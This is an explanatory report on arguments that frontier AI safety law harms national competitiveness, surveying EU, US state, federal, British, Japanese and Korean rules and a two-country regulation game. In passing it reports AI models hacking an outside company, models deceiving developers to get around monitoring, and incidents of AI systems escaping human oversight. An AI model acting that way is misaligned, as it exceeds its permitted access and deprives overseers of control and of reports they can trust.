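# Competitiveness and race arguments against binding frontier AI regulation

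## The argument and the rules it is aimed at

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, governments have argued over whether to impose safety duties on these companies by law or rely on their voluntary commitments. One objection to legal duties, the competitiveness argument, is that strict rules will drive developers abroad or hold them back while rivals in other countries, above all China, pull ahead. In Europe, people who make this argument often cite the 2024 Draghi report on the EU economy. In the United States, the argument has shaped federal policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, describes how the Trump administration set out to win an AI race against China and remove regulation it considered burdensome.

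The objection rests on five claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

1. Safety rules cost developers something. What matters is the incremental compliance cost, meaning what a rule makes a company spend beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a company already tests its models for dangerous abilities, a law requiring those tests may add little more than paperwork.
2. Rivals elsewhere do not bear that cost. This is false wherever a rule applies to everyone who sells in a market, foreign firms included. It also weakens if companies adopt EU rules worldwide because they want access to the EU market, a pattern that scholars call the Brussels effect.
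3. Developers therefore slow down or leave. Moving an activity to a place with lighter rules in order to escape stricter ones is regulatory arbitrage. A cost can be real and still be too small to pull a laboratory away from its staff, investors and customers.
4. The country's loss outweighs the safety gained. A delayed product is a loss, but a minor one next to a serious accident that the rule prevented.
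5. Voluntary commitments give most of the safety without the loss. This fails if companies water down their promises when competition gets tougher.

The argument needs all five claims to hold. Someone who thought each claim 80% likely, given the ones before it, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance of being right. Defenders can fairly reply that if losing a technological race would be disastrous, even a one-in-three chance is a reason to hesitate. But that reply depends mostly on how large the loss would be, which needs evidence. Showing that one claim is false also proves less than critics of the argument sometimes suppose, because a rule that drives no developers away could still be useless or badly drafted.

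### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

Binding regulation means rules set in law, with penalties for breaking them. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, which no authority can enforce as such. A prominent example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the signatories promised to test models before release, invest in safety research and stop development if they could not guarantee safety. The promises came with no detailed instructions or oversight mechanism.

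Binding rules and voluntary commitments overlap in practice. California requires a large developer to write its own safety policy and can fine it for breaking that policy, which makes the company's own promises enforceable. The EU has a voluntary code, but the statute behind it binds companies whether or not they sign. Binding and voluntary frameworks also share much of their content. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found four measures in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

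A law therefore mostly adds someone with the power to act when a company does not do what it said it would. California's legislature gave roughly this reason for SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, opens with findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

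### Four kinds of rule

Arguments about "AI regulation" often draw on laws that have little to do with frontier safety. Four kinds of rule need separating:

- A frontier safety rule is a duty on developers of frontier models to assess, reduce or disclose severe risks. California's requirement to publish a safety framework is one.
- An application rule is a duty on those who use AI for a purpose such as hiring, lending or medicine. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the "high-risk" uses that the EU regulates.
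- Privacy rules govern personal data, whether or not AI is involved. The main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.
- Competition and copyright rules govern how firms treat rivals and protected works. The EU expects developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, which covers among other things how they collect material from the web.

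The EU's AI Act combines duties on frontier safety, AI applications and copyright. It covers both OpenAI and a small firm selling recruitment software, but through different parts that apply from different dates. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers since August 2026. Certain organisations that deploy high-risk systems do not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A survey in which European firms complain about the AI Act is therefore weak evidence about frontier safety rules unless it has separate questions about those rules, and a study of the GDPR is even weaker evidence.

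### What the frontier safety rules require

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They all must document their models and adopt a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source releases. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The main test is how much computing power, or compute, was used in training, and the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models above that threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

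The Act states these duties broadly. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out the detail. Thirteen scientists drafted it over eleven months with input from more than 1,000 participants. Signing is optional, but a company that follows the Code gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it complies with the Act, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

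Under the safety chapter, a company assesses four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and assess again, or hold the model back. It describes its method in a framework and its results in a report on each model. Independent evaluators must also test new models, unless a model is close to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. AI Frontiers points out two sizeable gaps: companies decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, and the Code does not cover models that they use only in-house.

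The Commission could not enforce the rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Uuk summarises an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who want the EU to follow up with evaluations, market removal and fines where needed.

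California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025) describes it as the milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Anyone who trains a model above the law's compute threshold must publish a basic report with each release, notify the state of critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Larger developers must also publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's emergency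 office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use.

SB 53 deliberately does not say how safe a model has to be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, checks what they claim, and uses the resulting evidence to write better policy later. The resulting law is narrow. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that it did not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked an outside company. Under the statute, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

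Governor Kathy Hochul signed a tougher version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. New York still requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks than California does.

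| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the strictest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
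| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in early December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The European regime is by far the heaviest of the three. It covers more models and more kinds of harm, and its top fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover would be $300 million, three hundred times California's cap for a single violation. None of the three requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has since gone further than California and New York by requiring independent audits. There is no comparable federal statute,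 but Congress could pass one that overrides the state laws, which is called preemption.

Even some people who are usually wary of regulation support rules this light. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the market-oriented think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that moves faster than prescriptive rules can. Anyone who claims that frontier safety law will cripple developers therefore needs to specify the law, because the claim is much more plausible for a licensing scheme than for SB 53.

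### What "competitiveness" could mean

In the AI debate, national competitiveness usually means a country's ability to keep and attract AI developers, investment and technical leadership, and people often switch between these different meanings. Economists distrusted the term long before AI. In *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, Krugman (1994) attacked the idea that countries compete the way companies do. A country does not go out of business as a company does when it cannot pay its workers and suppliers, and it has no bottom line. The trade balance cannot serve as one, since Mexico ran large surpluses in the 1980s because it was in a debt crisis and nobody would lend to it. Rich countries are also each other's main customers and suppliers, so they are not rivals in the way Coca-Cola and Pepsi are.

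Krugman also checked the idea against data. If foreign competition were making Americans poorer, their purchasing power should have grown clearly more slowly than their output, because their exports would buy less. From 1959 to 1973, output per working hour grew 1.85% a year and purchasing power grew 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, the rates were 0.73% and 0.65%. The fall in domestic productivity growth accounted for 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power, so foreign competition had very little to do with it. Krugman thought politicians liked the word "competitiveness" anyway because it helped them either justify hard choices or avoid them.

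ITIF (2011), a technology think tank, replied to Krugman that nations clearly do compete, and that a country that denies this can lose millions of manufacturing jobs before it notices. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, a journal article, argues that policymakers never understood competitiveness in quite the way Krugman assumed, and that he overstated its link to protectionism.

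For frontier AI the essay leaves a good deal standing. Krugman was writing about living standards, and he conceded that rivalry between countries for status and power is real. Much of the worry about China is about power. Laboratories can also move, so governments can compete for them in a way that they cannot compete for "growth". What survives of the criticism is a demand to name the thing that a country stands to lose. There are at least five candidates:

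- Where developers are based. A headquarters, a research laboratory and a sales office are different losses, and a company can open one abroad without closing another at home.
- Investment, whether money raised by AI companies or money spent on data centres. It also responds to interest rates and the price of electricity.
- Company formation. Most new AI firms build products on other people's models, so this measure says more about application and privacy rules than about frontier safety.
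- Model capability, usually the gap between a country's best model and the world's best on the same tests. This is the measure closest to the worry about a race.
- Adoption, the share of people or firms using AI. A country with no frontier developer can do well here, and a company that withholds a product from a market does harm here first.

A country can score poorly on any of them for reasons other than regulation, such as having had few AI developers before it had any AI law. Economists often address this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one. If investment in European start-ups falls by 10% after a new law while investment in comparable American ones falls by 8%, the estimated effect of the law is a drop of two percentage points. That estimate is valid only if investment in both groups would have changed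 by the same percentage without the law.

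## How governments used the argument to prefer voluntary commitments

### From licences to a "voluntary partnership"

In 2023 OpenAI wanted the US government to license companies like itself. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, its chief executive, Altman (2023), proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. A month later, OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a filing with an agency of the Commerce Department, suggested that developers might need a licence to build any model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licensed developers might have to assess risks before release and adopt the best available safeguards. OpenAI pointed out that airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks all work under licences, and suggested that companies renting out computing power might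 need them too. It said developers could offer voluntary commitments "even before new laws are fully implemented".

Altman already raised competition with other countries in his testimony. He wanted the United States to stay in the lead, and he noted that other countries were also developing the technology. But he proposed working out how licensing could apply worldwide, rather than treating competition as a reason to avoid licensing.

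President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. In it, he declared a policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025) and asked officials to write an AI Action Plan. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that when a large incumbent calls for safety regulation, governments should ask whom the regulation would benefit.

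The White House had invited comments on the Action Plan five days before Vance's speech. It received 8,755 by the mid-March deadline, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). In OpenAI's comment, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed that companies work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" (Lehane, 2025). Companies would share information about risks and new capabilities in return for classified threat intelligence, easier routes to government contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. He cited California's SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although the governor had already vetoed it.

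OpenAI cited China as the reason, arguing that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones and so burden only one side of the race. Its filing called this "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that Chinese developers could gain from a burden on their American rivals without relocating. Fortune (2025) summarized the company's message as suggesting that China would take the lead if OpenAI did not get its way.

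OpenAI also warned of a "patchwork" of 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That number is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because most bills never become law and the count includes AI bills on every subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed state bills on frontier risks that summer and identified three as the most significant, in California, New York and Michigan. All three concentrated on transparency and dealt less with liability than SB 1047 had, partly because of the controversy over that bill. State legislators had therefore already moved some way towards the industry's position.

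Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked for similar relief through a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risks and had often ignored the harm "misguided regulation" could do to innovation, national competitiveness and scientific leadership, but it did not estimate that harm. In the same filing, Google called a possible shortage of new energy supply "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term, so by its own account electricity was a more pressing limit than regulation on at least one part of competitiveness.

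Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the argument on 8 May 2025 at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, and should not impose European-style rules on its developers. His model was the light regulation of the internet under President Clinton. According to the *Washington Post*, Altman, who was again a witness, now thought that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

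Critics see OpenAI's reversal as proof that the China argument is a cover for commercial interest. The documents show that the company changed its position and that the new position would have reduced its costs and legal risk, but they do not show whether the belief or the interest came first. Circumstances had also changed between the two dates. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which OpenAI's filing described as at best on a par with several American models, but also as a sign that the American lead was narrow. Moreover, a company's interest tells us little about whether its argument is sound if the company looks self-interested whether it supports regulation or opposes it. People had made the same accusation against the licensing proposal, because a rich company can get a licence more easily than a start-up can, which was the point of Vance's remark about incumbents.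 In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as the law firm Jones Walker recounts.

### The campaign against state laws

OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its filing that only Congress could override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and automated decision systems. The bill covered laws on specific uses of AI, such as hiring, as well as frontier safety laws on catastrophic risk, even though very few companies that use AI to screen job applications are in a race with China.

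The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that are not really about the budget out of budget bills. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Commerce Committee got around this rule by requiring states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted money from a federal broadband programme. On 1 July the Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That vote makes it hard to claim that Congress as a whole accepted the competitiveness argument in 2025, at least as a reason for preventing states from regulating AI.

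The administration carried on without Congress. Its Action Plan, published that July, said AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out some federal funds. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. It described a race with adversaries for supremacy and said American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found onerous, and again used broadband money to pressure states. It also called for draft legislation to override state laws that conflicted with its policy.

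The order shows how easily this argument can be extended from one kind of rule to another. Its example of a harmful state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which regulates how AI is applied. That law might be a bad one, but a duty to avoid discrimination in lending or hiring has little to do with the contest over frontier models that was the order's justification. The administration was also less strict about China in another decision that week, which let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips there. Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* discussed the two decisions together. One can defend both, for example on the ground that Chinese dependence on American chips is useful, but a government whose main fear was losing its lead in frontier AI would have had reason to consider chip exports first. The podcast also describes a split among Republicans between allies of Silicon Valley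 and populists who distrust it. That split became more important over the next year.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much better at hacking than earlier systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The White House drafted a much milder order on AI and cybersecurity, under which developers could choose to show their most capable models to the government up to 90 days before release, so that officials and selected companies could find and fix weaknesses in their own software first.

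Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* quotes him as worrying that the order "could have been a blocker".

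This is the clearest case on record of a president giving the race with China as his reason for refusing a safety measure, and the measure was voluntary. Other explanations rest on unnamed sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes one as saying that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some who said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Axios also reports that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The calls are good evidence of access but weaker evidence of what the companies wanted, because Axios does not report what Zuckerberg or Musk said and describes the industry as broadly supportive of testing.

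Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, conveyed a worry held by some in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American development and give China the lead. The two law professors supported the order but took the objection seriously. A 90-day wait delays a laboratory's release relative to competitors that do not wait. The government's testing centre might not have coped, since companies had released six models in one recent three-month period. Officials who choose which firms get early access can also favour their friends.

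Frazier and Rozenshtein thought an order was worth those drawbacks. They argued that without one, the government would still seek access to dangerous models, but through private channels and on terms that varied from case to case. Politicians would also write rules in a panic after a serious AI-assisted cyberattack. The first prediction came true within three weeks.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process:

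1. The National Security Agency runs secret tests of hacking ability and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

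The window had shrunk from 90 days to 30. That fits the objection about speed, though the order does not explain the change. Another clause, already in the May draft, said that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This partly reflected existing law. Just Security points out that the president could not have created a licensing system without a statute, and the order did not invoke one.

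### How the framework became partly compulsory

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing statute to apply export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and the publicly available Fable. Export controls can apply inside the United States because giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it. The measure made the models unavailable to everyone, although the Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, describes it as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the models came back on 1 July.

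On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The company said the government had requested this. Altman called it "bad news", because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The request and OpenAI's agreement are on the record, but the claim that OpenAI acted out of fear is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because few companies would treat a request as optional two weeks after the same government had forced a competitor's best models off the market.

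The compulsion is therefore partial and informal. A developer that refuses to take part breaks no published rule, but it has to guess the consequences. It also has to guess the terms, because the administration finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, has gone to court to obtain the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

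The legal basis is also shaky. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained fit for this purpose. The government could have used its list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025. Officials justified the rescission on competitiveness grounds, saying the rule would stifle American innovation, and a year later they had to improvise a replacement.

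The delays give a rough sense of the disruption that improvisation caused. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited release. Both periods are shorter than the 30 days that a willing developer might wait under the order. But Anthropic's customers were already using Fable when it became unavailable, and losing a model in use is more disruptive than having it launch a month later. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It calls the result the worst version of licensing, because there was no formal test and no agreed threshold. Some in the industry came to miss the previous administration's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

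This does not show that the intervention was wrong. The Center for American Progress grants that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the episode weakens the version of the competitiveness argument that compares a licensing statute with developers releasing whatever they like, because even a government hostile to regulation will step in once a model looks dangerous enough. The more realistic comparison is between rules developers can read in advance and decisions they learn about on the day they are made.

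### Britain's version of the argument

Britain is not one of the two leaders in AI, so it cannot claim that regulating its laboratories would lose a race with China. Its argument is that a strict British rule might lead companies to invest elsewhere or release their models late in Britain, while American and Chinese developers kept building the same models for everyone else. Britain would then lose investment or wait longer for new models, and the global risk would fall very little.

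British official documents make the competitiveness argument plainly. The 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* warned that rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation, and it left existing regulators to apply a set of principles without new legal duties. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said Britain would not "rush to regulate". The 2025 *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the Labour government that followed, called Britain's approach "a source of strength relative to other more regulated jurisdictions". The argument about global risk follows from Britain's position more than from anything ministers wrote. Their usual reason for waiting was that the science was immature, and in February 2024 the Conservative government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation.

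Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would turn the companies' voluntary agreements on testing into law. The bill did not appear, and in February 2025 the *Guardian* reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Britain had joined the United States that month in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The government said publicly that the text lacked clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The government's general concern that regulation could harm competitiveness is on the record, but the evidence that this concern delayed the bill is secondhand.

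Unlike most middle powers, Britain has an AI Security Institute that tests leading American models before release. This testing depends on the developers' cooperation, and a company that resented a British law could become less helpful. But the institute also has little to fall back on if developers stop cooperating, a weakness Kyle's bill was supposed to fix.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea both wrote competitiveness into their AI laws but drew different conclusions from it. Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, as part of an effort to make the country the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. One of the Act's basic principles is to raise the international competitiveness of Japan's AI industry. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the Act imposes no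 fines. Although the Act is a statute, it is not binding regulation as this report uses the term.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also lists strengthening national competitiveness as a purpose, alongside protecting people's rights and dignity. Unlike Japan's Act, it contains a frontier safety rule. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, so the obligations do not fall only on Korean developers.

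South Korea's penalties reflect its fear of losing ground. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, about a fiftieth of California's cap for a single violation. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Even the maximum is negligible for a laboratory with billions in revenue, so such a laboratory will probably comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry. Still, South Korea's example shows that a middle power with AI ambitions does not have to stay with voluntary commitments. It legislated despite having domestic developers to protect and a much larger neighbour to worry about.

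### The binding bills of late 2026

The argument lost ground in Washington during 2026, first over state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal duties for large frontier developers in exchange for preemption of state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could override several state laws on developers, including those on frontier models. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it preempted so much. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

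On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. Its supporters did not dispute the importance of American leadership. The Alliance for a Better Future praised the bill for protecting Americans "while preserving America's leadership in AI", in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued that competing private verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules.

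Others stopped making that concession to speed. A summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped human oversight had given them new examples to cite. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate that American laboratories were "global leaders in innovation" but could not be trusted to set the rules for public safety. It asked for mandatory federal standards, compulsory independent audits and no preemption of strong state laws. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three AI bills were then pending in the Senate, including one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and that senators expected none of them to advance.

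*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that had been put forward by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the earlier draft had made overriding them a condition of a deal.

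- The revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest. It relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

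Of these powers, a limit on the growth of capabilities conflicts most directly with the race argument. It slows developers on purpose, whereas a testing rule slows them only as a side effect, and a good testing centre can shorten that delay. No American regulator can impose the same limit in China. Anyone who defends the limit has to argue that the American lead is large enough to give some of it up, that China would agree to something similar, or that uncontrolled development is dangerous enough to justify the loss.

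MONITOR faces a weaker version of the same objection. Hashim and colleagues observe that its licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so its opponents can no longer claim that the alternative is free release. They can still argue that a licensing statute may outlast the risk that justified it, whereas a president can drop an informal practice in a week. Its supporters can answer that companies planning billions of dollars of investment would prefer a more stable rule.

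The politics have also changed. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some Republicans no longer present safety and speed as opposites. Representative Nathaniel Moran, in an op-ed that Hashim and colleagues summarise, urged his party to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Industry positions are also harder to sort into two camps. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and read it as a victory of business interests over safety. He based the comparison on the text of the two bills but inferred the motive. OpenAI's leaders are again asking for standards, three and a half years after Altman first asked the Senate for licences.

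## Why a government may fear to regulate first

Much of the opposition to binding rules is opposition to regulating alone. In its 2025 filing, OpenAI complained that state laws would burden American developers but not Chinese ones. A simple game shows that this worry can be sensible even if every country would be better off with rules everywhere.

### A game with two countries

Countries A and B each decide whether to adopt a frontier safety rule. Safer models benefit people everywhere, so each country's rule is worth 3 to each country, and it costs that country's own industry 1. If only one country regulates, part of its industry, worth x, moves to the other. The table lists A's payoff first.

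| | B regulates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A regulates | 5, 5 | 2 − x, 3 + x |
| A does not | 3 + x, 2 − x | 0, 0 |

If both countries regulate, each gains 3 from its own rule and 3 from the other's, and loses 1. A country that regulates alone gains 3, and loses 1 and a further x.

Suppose x is 4. The two countries, A and B, then face a prisoner's dilemma. If both regulate, each gets 5, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one regulates, it gets −2 and the other gets 7. A therefore does better by not regulating, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither regulates and both get 0, when they could have had 5 each.

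Now suppose x is 1. If B regulates, A gets 5 by regulating and 4 by holding back. If B does not, A gets 1 by regulating and 0 by holding back. So A should regulate even if B does not.

A's preference switches at x = 2. When B regulates, A prefers to regulate if 5 is more than 3 + x. When B does not, A prefers to regulate if 2 − x is more than 0. Both conditions reduce to x < 2, where 2 is what a country gains from its own rule (3) minus what the rule costs it (1). The argument therefore depends on how much industry would actually leave, compared with what the rule is worth at home, and this is an empirical question that can't be settled by pointing out that countries compete.

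Even at x = 4, the game is a poor argument for relying on voluntary commitments. Both countries would gain most from a rule that binds them both, so they have a reason to negotiate one.

In the version of the argument about China, a country that regulates first risks losing its technological lead, even if no company moves abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some people expect the first country with human-level AI to gain global dominance. That would make the lead enormously valuable. But AI that powerful would also be more dangerous if its developers lost control of it, and the winner of the race would suffer along with everyone else. Someone who expects very powerful AI should therefore place more value on both safety and the lead. The paper concludes that the United States should work on safety both alone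 and with other countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) similarly argues that when every nation drops its safeguards to get ahead, they all become more vulnerable.

### Letting other countries do the work

A government may hold off on regulating even if no company would relocate, because it can free-ride on other countries' rules. Developers often sell the same model in many countries, so if the EU makes a company test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, people in a country with no AI law benefit too.

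Suppose x is 0 in the game, and a rule is worth only 0.8 to each country but still costs the country that adopts it 1. If both regulate, each gets 0.6. If only one regulates, it gets −0.2 and the other gets 0.8. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, even without relocation. The United States has particular reason to notice the problem, because most of the companies that would bear the cost are based there, while the benefit would spread around the world.

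Free-riding does not always prevent regulation. Suppose the first country's rule is worth 3 to each country, but a second country's rule would add only 0.5 because it would mostly repeat the same tests. If adopting a rule also leaves the adopting country worse off by 1, the second country will not regulate. The first country still gets 2, which is better than the 0 it would get if neither acted. It may resent its neighbour for getting 3, but it has no reason to repeal its rule.

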